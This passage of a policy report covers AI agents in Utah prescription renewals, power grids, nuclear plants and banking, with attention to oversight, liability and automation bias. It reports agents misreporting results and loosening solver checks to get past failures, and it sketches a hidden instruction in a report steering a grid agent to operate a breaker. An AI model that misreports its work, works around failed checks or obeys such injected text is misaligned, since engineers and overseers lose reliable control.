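Little independent evidence existed when the pilot began. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, which did not cover prescription renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), summarising a medical journal commentary from March, criticised the limited evidence and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings.

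After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic itself had rated the possible harm in each disagreement between the agent and a doctor, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

The update also mentions a red-team exercise, in which outside testers tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities to users with hostile intent. The Office replied that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduce the risk to typical users and that hard limits prevent the agent from supplying controlled drugs. These protections offer less reassurance about a patient who lies to get a drug on the list, perhaps because she cannot afford the blood test her doctor wants.

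The state has since started an independent review and published some results, which answers part of the March criticism. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are conducting the review instead of an official auditor. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The rate can't be calculated without the total number reviewed. It would be about 2% if they reviewed 600 renewals, but an alarming 13% if they reviewed 100. Doctronic could still be right that there have been no adverse events, since a risky renewal often does no harm.

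### The medical board's objection

The doctors on the state's licensing board were not consulted before the launch. On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. The board argued that each refill calls for a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

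The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, but invited it to examine the data and help assess future proposals. The Office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

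The reply is a good reason to continue phase one, but it does not answer the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a doctor's assessment. Phase one exists to prepare for those renewals. Officials promised that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving on from phase one, but without a pass mark the board cannot tell what would count as consistent safety.

### Compared with which kind of renewal?

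Much of the dispute is about what the agent replaces. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Both compare the agent with a doctor who knows the patient and thinks about her case.

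In a memorandum of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) instead compared Doctronic with existing ways of refilling prescriptions. It argued that requiring Doctronic to have a full medical record would hold it to a higher standard than any of them. Doctors in busy practices often approve refills from a queue, with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah already lets a pharmacist supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without a doctor's authorisation.

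The Office also admitted the weakness in its argument. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Doctronic's agent has neither advantage, and it deals mostly with long-term illness, where past test results are especially useful. Surescripts records can show that she collected her pills but not that her kidneys are failing, and a critique in a medical journal, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, points out that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

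The Office considered three options: requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or give the patient a free video appointment, encouraging this without requiring it, or changing nothing. It chose encouragement, with Doctronic recording the reason whenever a patient declines. A strict requirement would shut out many of the people who most need the service, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

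That is a reasonable trade for cetirizine, but the Office justified it for the whole list by arguing that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. The Office weakens that argument in the same memorandum by proposing to require current laboratory results before the agent renews certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. Nonalgorithmic adds that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, also needs blood tests for safe use. A stricter rule for these drugs alone would have excluded far fewer patients.

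The memorandum proposed several other limits for riskier drugs:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the agent should ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and certain other medicines. Any worrying answer should go to a doctor, and the patient should see one after about 90 days.
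- The agent should never renew a short course of steroids by itself. Patients who take prednisone long-term should see a doctor after 60 days and then every three months.

The Office credited members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards with raising these concerns in public. Clinicians had removed several risky drugs before launch but left flecainide in, which supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier. The new screening questions also leave out ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the list that can cause bleeding.

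The Office also wanted Doctronic to change its terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. These terms were hard to reconcile with an agreement that preserves patients' legal remedies. The state's slides later listed clearer terms on liability, better access to records and the removal of one drug among the improvements to the pilot.

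### What the pilot could gain

The case for accepting some risk is that many people don't take the medicines they need. The Office cites an estimate that this is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including cost and running out of refills. An agent that charges $4 and is available outside office hours could reduce some of that difficulty.

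No one has yet shown that Doctronic benefits patients. In its three-month update, the Office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as support in several languages, because it had scheduled most measurements for later phases. A useful study would compare how many days patients go without their medicine with Doctronic and with an ordinary clinic, and would also count missed appointments. Stanford Law School's summary warns that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, so an easy renewal might mean that nobody notices a new illness.

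### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme on October 5, 2026, before the evidence from Doctronic was complete. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots, for first acne prescriptions, prescription refills, and pelvic floor therapy care plans. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review. The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026), and this round included outside evaluators from the start.

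The acne pilot is the biggest step because Nolla Health's agent may write a patient's first prescription, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). With a renewal, a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the patient has usually taken it without serious harm. None of this is true of a first prescription. On the FDA's axes, the agent takes over more of the decision, while the seriousness of an error depends on the drug. A mild cream is unlikely to do much damage, but some acne drugs can cause severe birth defects.

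Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who sits on Utah's advisory group for health AI, had warned about this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk but worries that approving one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone first intended. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals. Each may look like a small step from the last, so the state would do well to publish what each pilot has to show before it approves the next.

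Utah is also considering what could replace temporary waivers. One option in the slides would treat an agent much like a new doctor. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would then enforce the rules. Other options are to keep the agent under a doctor's supervision, require evidence from structured trials, or oversee the model throughout its life. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

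The residency idea would divide the work sensibly between federal and state regulators, and Doctronic's three phases already resemble it. But a company can replace its model overnight and keep the name, whereas a doctor remains the same person after her residency. The licence would therefore have to cover a particular version of the model, with a new period of supervision after any material change.

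## What may an agent do in a power grid or a nuclear plant?

Energy companies use AI mainly to find documents, make forecasts and advise equipment operators. North American grid standards, US nuclear rules and British energy regulation contain no binding rules written for AI agents. Existing rules on qualified staff, access and safety still apply, and they leave an agent little room to operate important equipment by itself.

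### Errors that spread through the wires

A utility cannot reverse a blackout the way a bank can usually reverse a mistaken $180 credit. When a power line fails, its electricity shifts almost instantly to other lines. If one of those overloads and disconnects, its load shifts too. On August 14, 2003, a chain of failures like this cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and the main collapse took minutes. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working earlier that afternoon, so its operators did not notice the problem developing.

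Machines already act alone on the grid. A protective relay disconnects a damaged line in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve it. Engineers accept this because the relay follows a fixed rule that they can test thoroughly. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, calls this automation. It reserves "autonomy" for systems that respond to situations they weren't programmed for, which would include an agent built on a language model.

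Utilities keep control systems apart from office networks, so that someone who breaks into an email account cannot open a circuit breaker. An agent that both read reports on the office network and operated breakers would connect the two systems. A false instruction hidden in a report could then cause the agent to operate a breaker.

### Finding, advising and acting

An agent's work in energy falls into three levels.

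| Level | Example | What happens to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and drafting | Searching a plant's maintenance records | Staff may notice it when they read the document |
| Advising | Suggesting which power stations should run | An operator may reject it, if there is time |
| Acting | Discharging a large battery | It affects the grid at once |

Systems at the first level are in commercial use. EnergyGPT, which answers engineers' questions, would also belong at this level. At the second level, companies mostly use forecasting and optimisation models, not language-model agents. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes using machine learning to give operators real-time recommendations.

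For the third level, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Great Britain's energy regulator, gives examples such as software that controls battery storage and automated defences against cyberattacks, neither of which needs a language model.

### Document search at Diablo Canyon

The best-documented use of generative AI at a nuclear plant is at the first level. Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) owns Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant. It bought a search system for the plant, Neutron Enterprise, from a start-up called Atomic Canyon. Utility Dive reported that this would be the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant.

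Atomic Canyon trained its models to search nuclear documents, not to run a reactor. According to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*, it trained sentence-embedding models on 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts a question in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. Training on nuclear documents can teach such a model that "scram" and "reactor trip" both mean an emergency shutdown, though they share no words. Atomic Canyon developed the models, known as FERMI, with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to Enlit.

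PG&E installed the system in stages, beginning with the computer chips. The Markup reported in *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear power plant* (2025) that the company forecast full deployment by the third quarter of 2025. The system would then also search and summarise the plant's instructions and reports. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, roughly the work of seven or eight full-time employees. She called the system a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker", so the plant's staff still have to sign off the work.

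Summaries are riskier than search results. Suppose a procedure allows a technician to close a valve only after a certain pump has stopped. A search system shows her the whole procedure, but a summary might leave out the condition and still read well. She therefore needs to work from the current official procedure and use the summary only to find it.

In all of these accounts, the system has no access to the controls, and it barely meets this report's definition of an agent. But executives at both companies told Utility Dive that it could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating plants. The Markup reported that this possibility had led some lawmakers and AI experts to call for more guardrails.

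### Advice for people who run and plan the grid

Great Britain's system operator, NESO, is developing tools for the second level. Its control room decides which generators should run, both a day ahead and up to four hours ahead. NESO's *Volta – Advanced Scheduling Adviser* describes a £1 million project to build a tool for this work. The project began in May 2025 and was due to end in February 2026. A larger project, the Grand Optimiser, aims to improve the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. NESO's *Volta programme* lists Tapestry, part of Alphabet's innovation lab, as NESO's partner. The Smith Institute has a separate project on verification and validation. NESO expects better reliability and lower costs, but these are hopes rather than results.

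Connection studies are probably a better place to start using agents. Before a new solar farm or data centre joins the grid, engineers simulate whether it would overload any part of it. An agent could prepare and run the simulations and draft the report, and a mistake would affect the grid only if the engineers reviewing the study missed it. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for these studies, grid operations and real-time help for operators.

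### How a power-flow check rejects a bad plan

Grid engineers have a great advantage over the bank in the card dispute, because physics gives them a way to test many proposals before anyone acts. A power-flow program calculates the voltage at every junction, or bus, and the flow on every line. For each bus i, the active power entering the grid must satisfy

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ(Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

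V is the voltage, G and B describe the electrical connections between buses, and θᵢⱼ is the phase difference between the voltages at buses i and j. A similar equation covers reactive power, which helps support voltage. The program solves the equations together and checks that every voltage and flow is within its limits.

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts to a city, and each can safely carry 500. An agent proposes switching one off for maintenance at noon. The other two would then carry 450 megawatts each, which is within their limits. But grid operators also have to prepare for a failure. If one of the two remaining lines failed, the last would have to carry all 900 megawatts, so the software checking the plan rejects it. At 3 a.m. the city needs only 480 megawatts, which one line can carry, so the software can accept the same work then, regardless of how well the agent argued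 for it.

This check depends on accurate inputs. If the grid model does not show that another line is already out of service, the software could approve a dangerous plan. An ordinary power-flow study describes the grid only after it has settled, so engineers need other simulations to see whether it would stay stable in the first few seconds after a fault.

A nuclear plant has a similar barrier. Its protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, whatever an agent has recommended. The three regulators suggest combining AI with the simplest possible technology in this way, so that unknown failures of the AI do not cause harm. But they also warn against relying on the barrier too often. In their example, an AI system uses a turbine's maintenance records to recommend less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can force the reactor to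 shut down. This makes the plant less safe, even if the protection system works every time.

### How well do agents do on grid studies?

A conventional solver helps only if the agent uses it properly. *GridMind* (2025) describes an agent whose instructions include "Never fabricate solver outputs; always call tools for numerical data". The agent also checks its results, and if a check fails, it can loosen the solver's tolerances, try another method or ask the user for clarification. Loosening the tolerances is risky because a power flow that will not solve may mean that the real grid would collapse. An engineer should see the failure before the agent tries to work around it.

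An agent can also calculate correctly on the wrong version of the grid. *PFAgent* (2026) points out that an agent must keep every earlier change throughout a study. If an engineer removes a line in the first step and the agent reloads the original grid in the third, the later results will look normal but describe a grid that still has the line.

An agent can make mistakes even when it only reports a result. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) shows an agent running a power flow on a standard 14-bus test grid. The agent reports voltages above the limit of 1.05 (the normal level is 1) at buses 5, 6 and 7. In the grid's usual numbering, those voltages belong to buses 6, 7 and 8, so the agent was probably using software that counts from zero. The agent's list also omits the first bus, which the standard data fix at 1.06, above the stated limit. The solver calculated the voltages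 correctly, but an engineer who trusted the agent's summary could have checked the wrong equipment.

In September 2026, *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* tested four language-model agents on three planning tasks. The researchers judged that all four did well. On a task with uncertain conditions, every agent reached the correct solution in three rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed the fewest rounds of the four, but it missed a critical contingency, a possible equipment failure that the grid could not safely withstand.

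The agents also got their priorities wrong in one task. The instructions mentioned cost before feasibility, so the agents looked first for failures that would make electricity more expensive. An engineer would first look for failures with no workable solution, since these can mean a blackout. A broader search would have found one such case, the loss of the line between buses 15 and 16. The researchers propose using retrieval to give the agents more engineering knowledge. A utility could also have ordinary software simulate every single-line failure and list the unsolvable cases first, so that the ranking would not depend on the order of words in a prompt.

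Twelve combinations of agent and task are too few to give a useful error rate. Chehade and Zhu's wildfire study gives a better figure for a narrower job, with less than 10% of the fine-tuned model's switching plans failing. A utility would still have to simulate every plan, because one failure in every ten or twenty real operations would be unacceptable.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) checks an agent's claims with a hidden engineering test, however convincing its report sounds. In its pilot, agents looked for dangerous pairs of failures in a standard grid with 39 buses. The grid's 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 possible pairs, but the agents could check only a limited number. Agents differed in how they used their checks, whether they stopped too early and whether they could fix the problems they found. The pilot does not rank the models. A utility could use the same approach with its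 own grid if it hid the answers from the agent.

### The North American grid rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grid. In the United States, they become binding once the federal energy regulator approves them. NERC has discussed AI in real-time operations in a white paper, which adds no requirements. The standards on operators, access and configuration changes do not mention AI agents.

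The standard PER-003 requires grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. TOP-001 makes the company that operates the transmission system responsible for keeping it reliable, through its own actions or by instructing others. An agent can therefore recommend switching a line, but it cannot fill the certified operator's position. The standards do not specify how long an operator must spend on a recommendation. If an agent produced 40 recommendations in ten minutes, the operator would have 15 seconds for each, and her approval would be a weak safeguard.

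NERC's cybersecurity standards cover control systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They might cover a tool that operators rely on in the control room, but would normally exclude a search tool on the office network. The access rules were written for people. Before an employee gets electronic access to an important control system, the utility must train her, check her background and confirm that she needs the access. An agent cannot undergo a criminal record check, so the utility would have to treat it as software and apply these rules to the people who can instruct it. The utility must also justify each network connection into the protected zone, which makes it difficult to use a model that runs on a supplier's servers.

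### When a retrained model looks unchanged

CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, shows what can happen when a utility applies a rule for fixed software to a model. The utility keeps a baseline for each covered system, listing its operating system, installed programs, custom software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise and document any change from the baseline, work out which security controls the change could affect, confirm afterwards that they still work, and update the baseline within 30 days. For the most critical systems, it must also test the change before using it on the live system.

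Suppose a utility runs an advisory agent on its own computers, and the supplier sends a file of retrained weights. The program's version number and ports stay the same. If the utility lists the weights as software, the new file is a change from the baseline and the whole procedure applies. If it treats them as data, the baseline stays the same and nobody has to authorise the new file. Listing the weights as software is the cautious choice, since they largely determine what the agent recommends.

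When the model runs on the supplier's servers, the utility may see no sign that it has changed. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can change a tool's behaviour without touching the CIP-010 baseline, so the utility's change process may miss the update. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy that sells advice on this, but the warning follows from what the baseline contains.

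CIP-010's tests are about security, so a utility could follow the standard perfectly, confirm that an update opened no new port, and not notice that the agent now gives worse advice. The utility therefore needs engineering tests as well. It might test each model on 300 past situations in which engineers know the most dangerous failure. A rise from 291 failures found to 294 could mean that the new model found eight that the old one missed, but missed five that the old one found. An engineer should look at those five before the utility accepts the update.

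### What nuclear regulators have decided

The NRC has long allowed only licensed operators to handle the controls of existing reactors. An agent cannot get a licence, which requires a medical examination among other things, so a company that wanted an agent to move control rods would need an exemption or a new rule. The rules are less clear for uses further from the controls.

In June 2023 the NRC began to examine whether its rules were adequate for AI. It reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient", though some areas may need clarification. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, counts 71 guides with possible gaps, in eight categories. Some guides assume that a person carries out an action, and some testing programmes may leave AI out.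 Other guides require clean air and low radiation in the control room. According to NEI Magazine, if a plant ran without people, this guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead.

An NRC working group compared nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred various kinds of guidance and ranked new rulemaking and making no changes among the least desirable options. Dennis also accepts that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. This is compatible with the finding that the framework is sufficient, because the rules may well cover an AI system even though nobody has specified which evidence would satisfy them.

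The joint paper by the three regulators, like the FDA's discussion paper on medical devices, sorts systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. When a failure could seriously affect safety but people have time to check the output, they need a robust process for checking it. If they don't have time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures. The same document-search tool could be a minor risk when an employee looks up a training schedule and a serious one when an engineer uses it to plan maintenance on an emergency pump.

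The paper also states that there are "no specific standards" for an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. A regulator could reasonably expect the company to identify the existing standards on control rooms and safety software, find what they fail to cover, and protect against the remaining risks. For some uses, failure may have such serious consequences that a company would find it very hard to justify using AI at all. These are principles, not requirements, and approval in one of the three countries does not bind the others.

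### Britain relies on the ordinary licence

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's high-risk class for energy infrastructure. Ofgem's guidance, updated in May 2026, sets out good practice for all uses of AI in the sector. Its definition of an agent includes systems that send instructions to physical equipment, but the guidance has no separate requirements for them.

For AI that controls equipment, Ofgem suggests guardrails that keep the system in a safe state, an assessment of how a failure could spread, and training so that staff can recognise a malfunction and intervene. A company might also compare the AI's behaviour with that of a digital twin (a simulation of the real equipment) or a conventional control system. Ofgem accepts that nobody can fully test or explain an AI system, and expects the surrounding system to provide much of the reliability. It also warns that staff who rely on an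 agent may lose the skills they would need to take over if it fails.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), a summary of lessons from its work with companies, adds that governance should cover both how the model performs and how people review, challenge, approve and document its recommendations. A recommendation to spend £200 million on a new substation would therefore need stronger checks than a draft reply to a customer.

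Policy on more independent systems is still developing. In September 2026 the government published Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review that recommends clear governance as systems become more autonomous. It also began consulting on its own *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system*. A company that lets an agent control batteries still has to meet its licence conditions. Ofgem warns that using AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for one.

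## Who answers for an agent's decision when no person made it?

The firm that uses the agent answers for it, and in some industries a named person inside the firm does too. This is fairly settled, but what the named person has to do is less clear, because having staff approve every decision is expensive, and in experiments people who review a computer's suggestions miss many of its mistakes. Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies built the agent, when the agent belongs to the customer, or when it works in a team.

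### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt paid full price, claimed the discount and was refused.

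Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, saying it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

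The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. But the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to an agent that moves money, because a firm has to give the agent access to the payment system. In Britain, the FCA takes the same view of agents.

Some later lawsuits have also targeted suppliers. In July 2024 a US federal judge let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, on the theory that it acts on the employers' behalf. In May 2025 the same judge let the age discrimination claim proceed for a large group of applicants. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

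### Named people

In Britain, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of the areas she runs. If the bank breaks a rule in one of them, regulators can fine her, but they must show that she did not take the steps a reasonable person in her job would have taken.

The most useful example involves ordinary software. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the platform. A manager who launched the card-dispute agent after relying only on a supplier's brochure would be in a similar position. A manager who had asked for test results, kept the $500 ceiling and staffed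 the escalation queue would have a decent defence even if the agent still made mistakes.

American securities firms must put a registered supervisor in charge of each type of business, and software can't register. In medicine, a doctor who signs an agent's draft prescription normally answers to her licensing board for it, although Utah waived discipline for the named prescriber in its Doctronic pilot.

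The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets standards for financial regulation worldwide, proposed that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It dropped that guideline from its final guidance in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. As with medical licences, the threat of a ban would not deter a model.

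### The cost of approving everything

One way to make a person responsible for each decision is to have someone approve it first. Suppose the bank's agents make 5,000 decisions a day, counting credits, refusals and messages filed as routine questions. At three minutes each, the reviews take 250 hours. If an employee can review for seven hours a day, the bank needs about 36 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sickness. With only four, they would have about 20 seconds for each decision.

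The best argument for paying for the 36 people is that they review every decision before it reaches a customer, so nobody has to guess in advance which decisions are dangerous. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft suggested this approach for cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim.

The main objection is that the reviewers may not catch much.

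### Do reviewers catch the errors?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
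| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group went wrong on more than half of the scans with a bad suggestion.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), explanations did not stop a biased AI model from making clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Suggestions from a deliberately biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

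A better model may even make reviewers less careful. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI help, and those given a higher-quality AI were less accurate than those given a worse one.

Bank staff reviewing refunds might do better than the radiologists, because a transaction record leaves less room for doubt than a graded scan. But the bank can use the figures as a warning. If its agents make 5,000 decisions a day and get 2% wrong, that is 100 mistakes. Reviewers as good as the very experienced radiologists would leave about 55 of them uncorrected, and reviewers as good as the inexperienced ones would leave about 80.

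Human review can still help when the reviewer is better at the task than the agent. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, however, the combination did better than either. This is a reason for the bank to send experienced staff the cases they judge better than the agent does, such as when a customer seems to be under pressure, rather than have them check everything.

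### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risk, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

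Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, except for some biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. A bank could therefore comply by monitoring its credit-scoring agent and reviewing selected cases. The weakness of this approach is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians followed a biased model even when shown explanations of its output, so warning overseers about automation bias in training is unlikely to be enough. To test whether its overseers notice errors, a bank can add unannounced cases that it knows the agent got wrong.

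These duties will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, and probably never to the card-dispute agent.

### Regulators' doubts about human-in-the-loop

In May 2026, Bank of England and FSB executives considered human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They thought it more important to keep overall accountability, and wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used the technology.

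Banks and insurers had already said something similar at roundtables in late 2025, which the Bank of England (2026) summarised. Participants said that agents challenge the idea of a human-in-the-loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Firms would save a lot of money if regulators agreed, so their opinion should carry somewhat less weight than that of the officials, who had no such interest.

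The FSB's final guidance, published five months later, calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, which does not require a person to review every decision. A firm can reconcile this with the earlier position by reviewing the decisions that trigger approval and holding a manager responsible for the rest.

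### Watching, sorting and reserving

Instead of approving every action, a bank can let the agent work while someone monitors it. A supervisor watching the totals can notice that refusals have doubled, which a reviewer who sees one case at a time would miss. The supervisor can also use software to do the monitoring, which the FSB's draft calls "AI-in-the-loop". The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes the draft's approach to the limits of human review at scale.

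The supervisor acts after the harm has begun. If she needs 20 minutes to spot a fault and stop an agent that makes 5,000 decisions in a ten-hour day, the agent will have made roughly 167 more decisions by then. She may take much longer to spot the fault. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can take an unexpected action whose consequences are hard to see in real time, and that the problems can compound if the agent continues.

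Stopping the agent can also do damage. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported in July that the central bank was considering kill switches for trading. But some members of the Bank's consortium of industry and academic experts worried that a switch that shut off one system could also block payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The FSB's draft therefore includes a gradual version of the switch, in which the system hands work back to people in stages.

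A third approach sets an agent's autonomy according to how much harm a decision could do and whether the bank can reverse it. The OCC's risk tiers for banks are based on a similar idea. The FSB's draft suggests requiring approval from one or two people for transactions above a certain value. Staff can then spend more time on the riskiest decisions. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 daily decisions are refusals or large claims. Spending 12 minutes on each, four times as long as before, would take 80 hours a day, or about 12 people instead of 36.

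Reviewing only some of an agent's decisions depends on sorting them correctly, and a complaint misfiled as a routine question would go unreviewed. The manager who decides which decisions get reviewed may also have a budget to meet, and so a reason to review fewer. Sampling the unreviewed cases reduces both problems, so an examiner should ask about sampling first.

The fourth position is that people should make certain decisions even if an agent would make fewer mistakes. Supporters argue that someone who loses her home or medical treatment is owed a decision by a person who can listen to her, change their mind and answer for the result. EU law partly provides for this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, including for contracts, but the person affected can then usually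 demand human intervention. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency could be making such a decision just by producing a score, if lenders relied heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the score as the decision.

Reserving a decision for people leads to more errors if they are worse at it than an agent. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 6% of valid claims and an agent wrongly refuses 3%. For every 10,000 valid claims, keeping the decision with staff means 300 more customers don't get their money. For card disputes, it seems better to let the agent decide, provided customers can still appeal to a person. Reserving decisions for people is easier to defend when nobody can undo them and a low average error rate may hide serious errors in unusual cases.

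For most of the bank's work, the strongest argument is for sorting decisions by how serious their consequences are and monitoring the ones that staff do not review. This approach fails if nobody checks that the decisions are sorted correctly.

### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight also argue that the named person may be there only to take the blame. Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame falls on a human who had little control over what an automated system did. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

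A bank employee who has 20 seconds per case can't read the evidence, and her manager notices if she slows down, yet her name is on the refusal. The FSB's draft has a good test for such jobs, which is whether the overseer has enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. She lacks at least two of the three. The bank could fix this by giving her more time and judging her on the quality of her decisions instead of their number. Under the draft, firms should also investigate reviewers who approve everything without changes, though a very high approval rate may be reasonable if the agent is good.

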